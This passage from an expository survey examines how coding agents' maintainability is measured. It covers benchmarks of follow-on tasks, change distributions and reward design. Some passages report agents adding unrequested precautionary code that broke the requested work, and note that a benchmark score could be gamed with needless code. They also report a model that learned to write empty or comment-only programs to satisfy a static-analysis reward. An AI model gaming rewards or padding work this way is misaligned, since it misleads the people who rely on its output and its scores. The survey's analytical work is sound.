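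A cruder forecast uses the share of each type of maintenance, but surveys and counts give different shares. In the late 1970s, Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed managers, who estimated that corrections took about 17% of maintenance effort. In 2003, Stephen Schach and colleagues counted changes to the Linux kernel, the GCC compiler and a commercial product, and found that more than half were corrections. Of Sagitta's 117 requests, 61 (52%) were bugs, which is closer to the counts.

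Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. Suppose a team receives 100 requests: 60 corrections that take an hour each and 40 enhancements that take six hours each. Corrections are 60% of the requests but 20% of the 300 hours. The managers could therefore have been right about effort while Schach's team was right about numbers. The managers may also have guessed badly, and open-source projects in 2003 were very different from company systems in the 1970s.

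For M, the probabilities have to be shares of requests. The average request in this example takes three hours. Using shares of effort instead would give 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6, or five hours, because the enhancements' extra hours would be counted twice, once in the weights and again in the time per request.

### An audit of 147 later requirements

Sagitta's stakeholders were asked once, before the system was in use, whereas a coding agent working with a user sees each request as it comes and might guess the next one. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much information an agent has to guess from. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in which an agent builds something in an existing open-source project and then receives further requirements. In one task, the agent adds a menu to a drawing program for creating connected shapes,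 and the user later asks for the connectors to reroute when someone drags a shape.

The audit covered all 147 later requirements. For each one, the annotator first read only what the agent would have known at that point and wrote down up to three likely next steps. The annotator then saw the actual requirement and rated it on several scales, including how foreseeable the need was, how fully the earlier information determined the exact behaviour, and how risky guessing would have been.

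| Later requirement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direction foreseeable, exact behaviour largely settled, limited risk in building it early | 16 | 11% |
| Direction foreseeable, but exact behaviour unclear or a wrong guess too costly | 26 | 18% |
| New direction, or dependent on information not available earlier | 85 | 58% |
| Neither clearly foreseeable nor dependent on new information | 20 | 14% |

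The first row is the relevant one for an agent deciding whether to build something before anybody asks for it. For maintainability, the 42 requirements in the first two rows matter more, because a programmer can prepare for a change without knowing its details. Choosing between programs A and B only requires judging whether most requests will be for shapes, without predicting which ones. Some of the 85 might help with this too, since the earlier requests contained at least a weak hint of about half of them.

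But even on a generous reading, the earlier conversation did little to predict many of the requirements, and being unprepared for them could mean considerable extra work. Feng and colleagues judged that 93 of the 147 (63%) needed changes to several connected parts of the code or to its architecture.

These figures describe the benchmark better than they describe real users. Feng and colleagues started each task from at least two public requests that pointed in a common direction, then added compatible extensions and chose the order. The common direction probably made later requirements easier to foresee, but some of the additions probably made them harder to foresee. In one task, the agent first works on checking web-server modules and then on a helper for displaying lengths of time. Of the 147 requirements, 32 were related to the previous request only by belonging to the same product.

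The ratings are also partly a matter of opinion. Coding agents made the first set in batches of 49 requirements. In nine cases an indexing error had revealed the answer before the prediction, so a fresh annotator replaced those predictions. One of the paper's authors reviewed all 147 items, and a further model-assisted check led to three substantive corrections. Confidence in the final labels is high for 65 items, medium for 81 and low for one. Since the annotators rated foreseeability after seeing the requirement, hindsight may have made some of the 42 look more predictable than they were. But the annotators could use only the project and the conversation, while a product manager who talks to customers every week would have more information.

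### Defects in the agent's own code

About half of the requests at Sagitta were for bug fixes. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents foresee this kind of request. It used 212 pairs of real changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the second change fixed a bug that the first had introduced, with a median gap of 88 days between them. An agent received only the description of the first change, but its code had to pass the tests for both.

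On average, 11 models completed the stated task 60.7% of the time, but they completed it and also avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, at 24.5%. The study did not include stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, which Feng and colleagues had tested.

One task was to swap the order of two steps in a Python library. As a side effect, the new order made the library read a sequence of values twice, though Python can read that kind of sequence only once. All 11 models missed the problem, which a one-line change would fix.

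Patel and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble noticing the defects or repairing them. Noticing was the main problem, since five of the models fixed 91.2% of cases when the defect was described to them, but avoided the defect and completed the original task in only 19.9% of cases when it wasn't mentioned.

Asking agents to look for problems helped some models. A prompt to consider edge cases and missing details raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score on both tests from 18.4% to 31.6%, while its success on the stated task fell slightly, from 84.4% to 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 got worse on both measures. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed its finished code, its combined score rose to about 36%, but its success on the stated task fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. Some of the extra changes agents made as a precaution broke what they had been asked to build.

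The 14.8% figure comes only from defects that the original programmer missed and that survived until a later fix, so it doesn't measure how many defects agents foresee in ordinary work. The programmers whose changes Patel and colleagues used would have scored zero on the same cases. The study leaves out defects that people usually catch and those that nobody has found yet. It does show that, at least for difficult cases, the ability to carry out a change is a poor guide to the ability to anticipate it.

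When an agent foresees a defect and avoids it, the request to fix it never arrives, so the agent has changed the distribution it was trying to predict. A request for a new feature, such as another currency or shape, will probably still come even if the agent expects it, and the agent has to decide how much to prepare. Patel and colleagues' score doesn't penalise unnecessary precautions, so an agent could raise it by adding code for problems that never occur, which later maintainers would have to read and work around.

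## Experiments that judge code by later tasks

Experimenters can test how well a program handles some possible changes without predicting the real ones. They have someone make further changes to finished code, then record the results. We call each of these changes a follow-on task. Simula had to hire six developers for its three follow-on tasks. Coding agents now do the same kind of work cheaply, and since 2025 researchers have given them thousands of these tasks.

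Each experiment has to supply the inputs to the formula for M. Somebody writes the program, somebody chooses the changes, and somebody carries them out. Most of these experiments measure the difficulty of a change only by whether the resulting code passes hidden tests, so an agent that struggles for a long time before succeeding scores the same as one that succeeds at once.

### Generated changes to short programs

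A language model can invent the later changes. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, used GPT-4o in this way to build a benchmark called MaintainBench. They took 170 short Python problems from five existing collections, and GPT-4o turned them into more than 500 changed problems of four types. For the parcel-pricing function, the four types might look like this:

| Type of change | Possible example |
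|---|---|
| Functional extension | Price a whole order by calling the function for each parcel |
| Interface modification | Accept an optional currency, while old calls keep working |
| Data structure transformation | Take the parcels as a dictionary instead of a list |
| Error handling | Raise a specific error if the weight is negative |

GPT-4o also drafted a solution and tests for each changed problem, and people corrected them until every solution passed.

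In the experiment, a model writes a program for the original problem. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, then makes the changes, with instructions to alter as little as possible. It gets five attempts at each change, and the main score is the share of changes where at least one attempt passes the tests. Wang and colleagues define maintainability as an expected cost over a long series of changes, but they estimate it from single changes to the first program.

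They also tested systems in which several copies of a model divide up the work. In their own system, MaintainCoder, one copy analyses the requirements, another chooses design patterns, and others write, review and debug the code. AgentCoder and MapCoder are earlier systems that aim only at correct code. These are results for APPS-Dyn, a set of about 200 changes to problems of mixed difficulty:

| Who wrote the first program | Maintainability Index (higher is better) | Cyclomatic complexity (lower is better) | Changes made by GPT-4o-mini | Changes made by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
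|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 5.10 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| AgentCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 5.81 | 21.0% | 53.5% |
| MapCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 5.98 | 30.5% | 62.0% |
| MaintainCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 2.75 | 50.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.8 | 7.59 | 59.5% | 66.5% |
| AgentCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5 | 6.68 | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| MaintainCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 62.4 | 3.21 | 62.5% | 75.0% |

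The two static metrics give conflicting results for MapCoder. Its programs have a better Maintainability Index than those GPT-4o-mini writes alone, but a worse cyclomatic complexity. GPT-4o-mini also managed fewer of the changes to MapCoder's programs than to its own. On a set of harder, competition-level problems, the metrics conflict in the same way for both AgentCoder and MapCoder.

The index can improve even when cyclomatic complexity gets worse, because it gives complexity very little weight. Wang and colleagues used a version that runs from 0 to 100 and includes a term for comments. In their formula, the rise in complexity from 5.10 to 5.98 lowers MapCoder's score by about 0.1 points, while comments can raise it by as much as 29.

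Another score, the share of lines that GPT-4o-mini had to change, also needs careful interpretation. It was 140% for GPT-4o-mini's own programs, because the model added and deleted more lines than they contained, and 29.4% for MaintainCoder's. But the model changed slightly more lines in MaintainCoder's programs, 19 against 17. The percentage is lower mainly because those programs are several times longer. Wang and colleagues think the percentage reflects maintenance effort better than the line count does, since well-organised code often has more lines. That may be true, but a longer program doesn't reduce the work of editing 19 lines.

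The second modifier makes an even bigger difference. When Gemini 2.5 Flash makes the changes, MaintainCoder's lead over plain GPT-4o-mini falls from 15 points to 1, or about two changes out of 200. In the group where DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programs, MaintainCoder's lead grows from 3 points to 8.5. Wang and colleagues describe their conclusions as consistent across the two modifiers, and MaintainCoder does come first in both groups with either one. But the ranking below first place changes. As the modifier, GPT-4o-mini did much better with DeepSeek-V3's own programs than with AgentCoder's, while Gemini did slightly better with AgentCoder's. The programs and the changes were the same, so the reversal must be due to the modifier or to chance.

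### Agents that extend their own code

If a program is only a dozen lines long, whoever modifies it can simply start again, so the original design may hardly matter. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used longer series of changes. It has 36 problems, written by hand and divided into 196 stages, with three to eight stages per problem. An agent writes a program for the first stage and then extends its own code at each later stage. It sees the new specification and the existing code, but not the tests or its earlier conversations. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

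In one problem, the agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code:

| Stage | What the tool has to do | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a pattern of characters) | First version |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too | Languages |
| 3 | Match the structure of code, with placeholders for its parts | A kind of rule |
| 4 | Select parts of the code by type, and fix matches automatically | A kind of rule and an operation |
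| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files | Languages |

This closely resembles the shapes example, with languages in place of shapes and kinds of rule in place of operations. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version has to rework it at stages 2 and 5. An agent that prepares for more languages avoids this. But if it builds everything around regular expressions, it may still have to rewrite the core of the program at stage 3, because regular expressions can't describe the structure of code.

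An attentive agent could guess some of this in advance. The first specification already gives each search rule an optional list of languages, although "python" is the only permitted entry, which suggests that the tool will later support others. But the specification allows exactly two kinds of rule, with no hint of the third.

Orlanski and colleagues removed draft problems that didn't meaningfully test design decisions, and others that the best agents could solve in one go. This is sensible for a benchmark about design, but it makes the 196 stages a deliberately difficult selection of changes.

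None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages (29 of 196). The tests at each stage include those from earlier stages, so one mistake at stage 2 can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages if only the tests for the new stage count, and 66.8% if only the tests for the main functions in the specification count. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

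Besides running tests, Orlanski and colleagues measured two static properties of the code at every stage. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. They first give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass of all functions that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 30, and ten functions of 9 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 300 and the small ones have a mass of 9 each, so erosion is 300/390, or 77%. If a programmer splits the large function into pieces whose complexity is 10 or less, erosion falls to zero, even though the program still makes the same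 decisions.

Erosion rose from start to end in 77% of the runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, for example, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, in which each of seven options had a nearly identical pair of branches.

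For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The difference in level is large and hardly depends on how popular the human projects are, but the two groups didn't do the same work. A step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while a step for a human project is the interval between two commits sampled from its history. The agents were also writing small new programs, whereas many of the human projects were large and mature, and people had chosen to keep them going. A high score also isn't necessarily a fault. Hugging Face's `transformers` library, the most prominent exception among the human projects, has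 a verbosity of 0.451, which is above the agents' average. Its files repeat a lot of code because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of language models. As with the tax rule, whether this is wise depends on how often the copies have to change together.

For maintainability, it matters more whether erosion makes the next change harder, and in these runs it barely did. Erosion at one stage had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next stage and 0.167 with its cost. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. File size was also a useful guide in Sjøberg's study of human developers.

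Direct attempts to reduce erosion support the same conclusion. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, such as needless checks and huge functions, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the cost per stage rose by about 11%. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents working on SlopCodeBench received reports on the complexity of the functions they had changed and were asked to reduce each one to 6 or below. Erosion then stayed at or below 0.022 at every stage for all four models tested. So agents can remove nearly all the erosion when given complexity reports, but the weak correlations give little reason to expect this to make later stages much easier.

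### Human and agent versions of the same functions

In SlopCodeBench, the same agent writes the code and maintains it. If it fails at stage 4, its earlier code may be hard to extend, or the agent may just be bad at the stage 4 task. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to hold the task and the maintainer fixed and vary only the code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) uses this design to compare cleaner and less clean code in whole repositories. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare code by different authors, in a framework called CodeThread.

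The researchers started with real GitHub issues that had solutions and tests from the original developers. They took the code as it stood before each issue was resolved and deleted the bodies of certain functions, keeping only the names and arguments. A language model described what the missing code should do, and an agent wrote it again. This gave them two versions of the same functions, one by the original developers and one by an agent. The model that had rewritten the functions then tried to resolve the issue in both versions.

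Patel and colleagues kept an agent's version of the code only if it passed the tests that the old code passed and still failed the tests for the later issue. This excluded versions that were already broken or had already resolved the later issue. The experiment used 1,377 issues from 78 repositories and four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the 406 issues that all four models could attempt under these conditions, the models resolved about 51% when building on human code and 46% when building on agent code.

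The gap depended on the type of task. The figures below are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model did worse on agent code. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.

| Later task | Issues | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | −7.62 | +0.48 | −3.81 | −5.24 | −4.05 |
| New feature | 104 | −2.88 | −2.88 | −15.38 | −3.85 | −6.25 |
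| Refactoring | 70 | −7.14 | +2.86 | −15.71 | −12.86 | −8.21 |
| Feature and refactoring | 22 | −4.55 | 0.00 | −18.18 | −4.55 | −6.82 |

On average, human code was the better starting point for every type of task. In GPT-5's column, agent code was ahead by one bug fix and two refactorings and behind by three new features, but these differences are too small to establish a rank reversal.

Individual cases give a better idea of how much the author mattered. Across all models and benchmarks, Patel and colleagues made about 2,560 comparisons. In about 2,100 of them, the model either succeeded on both the human and agent versions of the code or failed on both. In the other 454, it succeeded on only one, which was the human version 292 times (64.3%) and the agent version 162 times. If the author made no difference, we would expect about 227 each, and chance alone would almost never produce a split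 this uneven.

The 162 wins for agent code are harder to interpret, because each model tried each version only once. Agents vary from run to run, so a model that can resolve an issue about half the time will often succeed on one version and fail on the other even if both are equally easy to change. If all 162 wins for agent code were due to chance, human code should also have won about 162 times by chance, leaving 130 of its wins that were due to the code. At the other extreme, the agent's version could really have been easier to change in all 162 cases. The true number is probably in between, and repeated runs would help estimate it.

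Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would win. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay the same, on the 405 cases with complete data. Four of the features compared static metrics for the two versions before the later task: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and lines of code. None of these four helped predict the winner, with odds ratios from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no effect. The estimates are imprecise, though. The uncertainty range for cyclomatic complexity is 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect is still possible.

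The same four metrics did little better when measured after the later task. Only a difference in lines of code was significant, and it can't be used for prediction because it includes the solution itself. Human code also tended to win on easier issues. All the features together explained only a small part of the outcome.

The most informative feature was a change in how the code handled unusual input or errors. When the agent's version differed from the human one in this way, the odds of a win for human code were 1.83 times as high. The original parcel function, for example, stops with an error if the weight is missing. An agent rewriting it might treat a missing weight as zero and charge 5. Both versions pass the tests if no test leaves out the weight. If a later issue requires the shop's website to warn customers about missing weights, a maintainer who relies on the error will find that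 it never occurs.

A language model labelled these differences. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48 on whether the difference concerned input or errors. Patel and colleagues also had a model examine the 262 human wins in which the agent's version behaved or worked differently. The model traced the failed test to that difference in 54 cases (21%). For most of the others, the cause is unknown.

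It is debatable whether such a difference makes code less maintainable or just slightly wrong. The experiment also favours human code in one respect, because the developers wrote the later solution and its tests for a project that contained the human version. Anything the project implicitly relied on was present in that version but may have been missing from the agent's.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, which language models wrote from changes and tests in the histories of 140 Python repositories. In one part of the study, each model was given the same request starting from the developers' code and starting from its own code, which had passed all the hidden tests for the earlier requests. Across 11 models, results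 on the model's own code ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better than on the developers' code, and averaged about 1 point worse.

This is much less than the average gap in CodeThread, but these models also rarely fail. Across the ten models in the main table, failures rose from about 5.5% of requests on human code to 6.4% on agent code, or by roughly a sixth. In CodeThread, they rose from 49% to 54%, or by about a ninth. The absolute increase is very small for the newer models, but the relative increase is no smaller than in CodeThread, so it isn't clear that the code they write has become easier to build on.

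Undetected mistakes mattered much more than who wrote the code. When a model continued from code containing a mistake it had just made and not noticed, its failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, partly because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But when models tried the same requests on the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often. In experiments where agents build on their own unchecked work, poor scores at later stages may therefore be due more to old bugs than to awkward design.

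### Changes from project histories

Cuadron and Gupta's requests follow the order in which real developers made their changes. Two other benchmarks use project histories differently. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories. On average, the later version in a pair is 233 days and 71 commits after the earlier one. An agent starts from the earlier version, which human developers wrote, and tries to make it pass all the tests of the later version.

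The agent gets its requirements from a second agent, the "architect", instead of from the developers' original requests. The architect looks at which tests still fail and writes up to five of the most urgent requirements. The first agent implements them, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The architect's requests in round 5 therefore depend on what the first agent did in rounds 1 to 4. Two coding agents that start from the same version can face different requests, just as users ask for a fix to an invoicing program only if theirs is faulty.

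After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the two versions the agent has closed. Their overall score is an average of these results, weighted by a parameter γ. All rounds count equally when γ = 1, and a larger γ gives more weight to later rounds. Suppose that over three rounds, one agent closes 50% of the gap in the first and then makes no further progress, while another closes a total of 20%, then 50%, then 70%. The first agent scores higher with γ = 1 (0.50 to 0.47), but the second scores higher with γ = 2 (0.57 to 0.50).

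Real rankings also changed this way as γ increased. Models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek moved down, those from Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), Zhipu and Alibaba moved up, and Claude models stayed near the top. Most of the 20 models broke previously working behavior in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half.

Chen and colleagues also compared the solutions that passed with the developers' own. For all 20 models, the solutions usually had a worse Maintainability Index than the developers' code, but for 15 of them, they usually did better on Pylint, a tool that checks style, such as line length and names. Here again, the result depends on the choice of static metric.

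*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows individual features that developers extended several times. It reconstructs 73 such features, in 263 stages, from the histories of 53 repositories in four programming languages. For one feature, the agent first adds a function that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for files as input. The agent writes the first version and all the extensions in one continuous session, without being told whether a stage has passed.

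Ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time on average, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 83.6% and 49.3% on these measures. Features with two stages worked in 44.4% of runs, compared with 1.5% for features with five or more.

Most of this decline seems to come from failures adding up across stages rather than from code getting steadily harder to extend. When all earlier stages had passed, agents passed the next one between 67% and 78% of the time, with no downward trend as the feature grew. Runs that passed every earlier stage were probably on the easier features, though, which could hide some deterioration. Even at a constant pass rate of 70%, only 17% of five-stage features would pass every stage. Earlier mistakes made a larger difference than the growth of the feature. Agents met the new requirements of a stage 70.2%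 of the time after a stage that had passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that had failed. Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the later failures.

### The change distributions behind the scores

Each of these benchmarks averages over its own list of changes, usually with equal weights. It therefore has a reference distribution, even though none of them describes it as a forecast:

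| Benchmark | Who wrote the first code | Who made the changes | Mix of changes | Changes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaintainBench | Tested model | GPT-4o-mini | About a quarter of each of four generated types | 1 |
| SlopCodeBench | Tested agent | Same agent | Hand-written extensions that test design decisions | 2 to 7 |
| CodeThread | Human developers or tested agent | Tested agent | 52% bug fixes, 26% features, 17% refactoring, 5% features with refactoring | 1 |
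| Cuadron and Gupta's chains | Human developers | Tested agent | Changes to code that came with new tests | 20 |
| SWE-CI | Human developers | Tested agent | Differences between two versions of a project, most urgent first | Up to 20 |
| FeatureArc | Tested agent | Same agent | Extensions of a single feature | 1 to 9 |

The proportions of each type of change mostly result from how the researchers collected their tasks. MaintainBench has as many new data structures as functional extensions because GPT-4o produced one of each from each problem. Bug fixes make up half of CodeThread because two of the four benchmarks it draws on contain only bug fixes.

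The mix of tasks can change the results considerably. GLM did 3.81 points worse on agent code for bug fixes and 15.71 points worse for refactoring. For a team that needs nine bug fixes for every refactoring, the average penalty would be about 5 points. For a team with the opposite mix, it would be about 14.5. A buyer deciding whether to pay for human programmers might reasonably choose differently in the two cases.

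Like a list of scenarios for comparing architectures, SlopCodeBench leaves out changes that every design handles well. A typical maintainer gets many of these, such as a new price for heavy parcels, so the pass rate on the benchmark's stages poorly estimates how often agents would succeed over an ordinary year. The stages also come in a fixed order, and the order can determine which design does better, as it did in the shapes example. An agent that designs its search tool around kinds of rule might do better if stage 3 came before stage 2.

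Change requests taken from real project histories are a biased sample, even though they aren't invented. Most are for changes that came with tests, in projects that stayed active. Requests that the original design made hard to implement are also likely to be missing, so an agent whose design handles them better would rarely benefit from it.

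## What a score from sampled tasks establishes, and its use as a training reward

MaintainBench scores a program by single changes to it, but Wang and colleagues define maintainability as the effort of a whole series of changes:

M(C₀) = E[ Σ γ^i × M(C_i → C_i+1) ]

C₀ is the first program, C₁ is the program after one change, and so on. M(C_i → C_i+1) is the effort of one change, and the sum runs over the series. The discount factor γ gives later changes less weight. If γ is 0.9, the tenth change counts 39% as much as the first. E is the average over all the series of requests that might arrive. That average requires a probability for each series, so the formula depends on a change distribution even though it has no symbol for one.

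Nobody can simulate every possible series. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate M(C₀) by the average effort of N single changes, each made to the original program:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ M(C₀ → C₁)

They justify this by maintainability's "intrinsic nature", which they think allows a limited number of probes to replace unlimited evolution.

### The assumption behind limited probing

Limited probing would work perfectly if the effort of every change were the sum of two numbers, one for the program and one for the change:

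cost(C, d) = q(C) + h(d)

Some changes would still be harder than others, but the gap between two programs would be the same for every change, so a single change would be enough to rank them. Any sample of changes would also give the right order if the gap varied in size but always favoured the same program.

On the relational view, neither condition holds for every pair of programs. For A and B in the shapes example, the gap is 3 places in A's favour for a new shape and 4 in B's favour for a new operation, so probing with new shapes gives no information about new operations. The original parcel function and its scrambled copy come much closer to meeting the weaker condition, and a few probes would be enough for them. Limited probing is therefore reasonable for some pairs, but researchers have to check this for each comparison. One partial check would be to rank the programs separately on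 each of MaintainBench's four types of change.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the four types representative by matching them to the standard categories of maintenance, and noted that adaptive and perfective work makes up about 80% of the total. But adding a shape and adding an operation are both perfective, so a sample can have the right share of perfective work and still have the wrong value of p.

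### Changes after the first

The estimate also drops every change after the first. With γ at 0.9 and a series of ten changes, the first change has only 15% of the total weight in the original formula but all of it in the estimate.

The shapes example shows how this can give the wrong ranking. Suppose users will request three shapes and two operations. If a tester tries each of the five changes separately on the original programs, a change requires edits in an average of 2.6 places for A and 2.8 for B, so A looks slightly better. But when the same changes arrive in sequence, B needs fewer edits if the shapes come first and A needs fewer if the operations come first, and testing single changes can't distinguish these two cases.

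In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues give later rounds more weight, which is the opposite of discounting. They want to reward an agent that works slowly at first to produce a design that is easier to extend. They base this on the definition in ISO/IEC 25010, but that definition does not assign weights to early and late changes. A firm that plans to replace a program in two years has good reason to discount later changes, while a firm that will depend on it for twenty years may not.

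### Sampling error and the wrong distribution

A score from sampled tasks can be wrong because the sample was unlucky. Suppose researchers draw tasks from a pool with equal numbers of new shapes and new operations. Over the whole pool, B needs 0.5 fewer edits per change than A. But A comes out ahead in any sample of ten tasks that has six or more new shapes, which happens 38% of the time. The 95% margin of error falls to just under 0.5 edits with about 200 tasks, and to 0.07 with 10,000.

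The score can also be wrong because the pool differs from users' future requests. If users request three new shapes for every new operation, A needs an average of 1.25 fewer edits per change than B. Drawing 10,000 tasks from the evenly split pool would still put B ahead by about 0.5 edits per change, and drawing more would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

Published margins of error normally cover only the chance variation in which tasks were sampled. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. They succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code, with a 95% interval from 4.1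 to 7.2.

That interval is narrow because there were 1,996 paired attempts, but it doesn't account for differences between these changes and those another team will face. The developers' versions typically altered 17 lines outside the tests, and Pan and colleagues left out documentation changes, formatting and refactoring with no visible effect. A team that spends much of its time reorganising a large program could see a very different gap.

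### How much the mix can shift before the ranking changes

We can use the total variation distance between two distributions to calculate how far a ranking under one will carry over to the other. This distance is half the sum, over all possible changes, of the absolute difference between their two probabilities. It is also the smallest share of requests we would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If the share of new shapes rises from 50% to 60% and the share of new operations falls from 50% to 40%, the distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1.

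Take the cost gap between two programs for every change, and let the range be the highest gap minus the lowest. Then

shift in the mean gap ≤ range × total variation distance

The bound holds because swapping one request for another changes the gap by at most the range, and the distance is the share of requests we swap. It assumes the maintainer stays the same.

In the shapes example, let the gap be A's cost minus B's. The gap is 4 for a new operation and −3 for a new shape, so its range is 7. When p is 0.5, the mean gap is 0.5. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to hold if the distance is less than 0.5/7 = 1/14, or about 7 percentage points. Increasing p by 1/14 brings it to 4/7, the break-even point.

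The ranking is more fragile when both programs handle many of the requests equally well. In the earlier mix, where 80% of requests correct a single formula, the mean gap is only 0.1 and the range is still 7. Changing 1/70 of all requests (1.4%) from new operations to new shapes is therefore enough to make the two programs tie. This bound is for the worst case. If the extra shapes replace formula corrections instead, 3.3% of all requests must change.

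For pass-or-fail scores, the gap between human and agent code on any one task lies between −100 and +100 percentage points, so replacing a task with another can change its gap by at most 200 points. In CodeThread, models did about 5 points better on human code than on agent code. Without assuming which tasks resemble each other, we can be sure that models would still do better on human code only if less than about 2.5% of the tasks were replaced. To say more, we have to assume that tasks of the same type have similar gaps.

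### Reweighting CodeThread's results

With that assumption, a team can replace the benchmark's mix with its own. The gaps that Patel and colleagues found for GPT-5 are a convenient example because they differ in sign: +0.48 points for bug fixes, −2.88 for new features and +2.86 for refactoring, where a plus means that GPT-5 did better on agent code. Here are two possible teams:

| Team | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring | GPT-5's expected gap on agent code |
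|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains a mature library | 60% | 10% | 30% | +0.86 points |
| Builds a young product | 30% | 60% | 10% | −1.30 points |

The first result is 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.1 × 2.88 + 0.3 × 2.86. Agent code would be the better starting point for the library team, and human code for the product team.

This illustrates the arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5's ranking depends on the mix. The 0.48 points are one case in 210, and over all 406 shared issues, GPT-5 resolved exactly as many on agent code as on human code. GLM, by contrast, did worse on agent code for every type of task, so no reweighting of those types would put agent code ahead.

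Reweighting can't account for a kind of change that the benchmark never sampled. Suppose 5% of the requests for the drawing program are for something new, such as an undo button, and each takes 30 more edits in program B than in A. If the other 95% are evenly split between shapes and operations, A needs about one fewer edit per change on average, although the original sample put B ahead by half an edit. The bound has the same limitation, because its range has to include the gap for changes that nobody has tried.

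### Rewards in published training methods

A developer could use a score from follow-on tasks to train a coding agent as well as to evaluate one. The published rewards surveyed so far rely mainly on tests and static checks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that tests and other ways of running the code were the main reward wherever the code could run. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, 124 of which trained the model. Only a minority of these aimed at readability or maintainability, using cleaned-up training data, ratings from a language model, or rewards from static analysis tools.

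Static checks are popular partly because they are quick to run. In *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), using Pylint to compute the reward saved about three seconds per attempt compared with running tests. The Pylint reward also raised one model's score on a set of short problems from 53.9% to 67.1%, because the model had passed too few tests to learn much from the test results. But that score measures whether the programs are correct, not how easy they are to change.

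Training a model against a static check improves its score on that check more reliably than it improves other measures of the code. Kadam rewarded two small models for code that passed its tests and had no findings from a static analyser. After training, the larger model's code had 12.9 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, compared with 19.2 for the untrained model given the same number of attempts. A language model's rating of the code rose only from 4.48 to 4.51 out of 5. Yet the issue count had agreed well with Kadam's own ratings of 440 programs, with a correlation of −0.81, so a measure that agrees with people's judgement may still be a poor target for training.

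*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* introduced a reward for secure and maintainable code. Kadam reports that a model trained on this reward alone learned to write empty programs or only comments, so the method also rewards correctness.

No published work yet seems to reward an agent for how well later changes to its code go. The closest examples are *CROCODIL* (2026) and *GitHarness* (2026). *CROCODIL* trains a model to edit functions that another model wrote, and the reward goes to the editing model. *GitHarness* trains an agent to keep track of a user's changing requirements.

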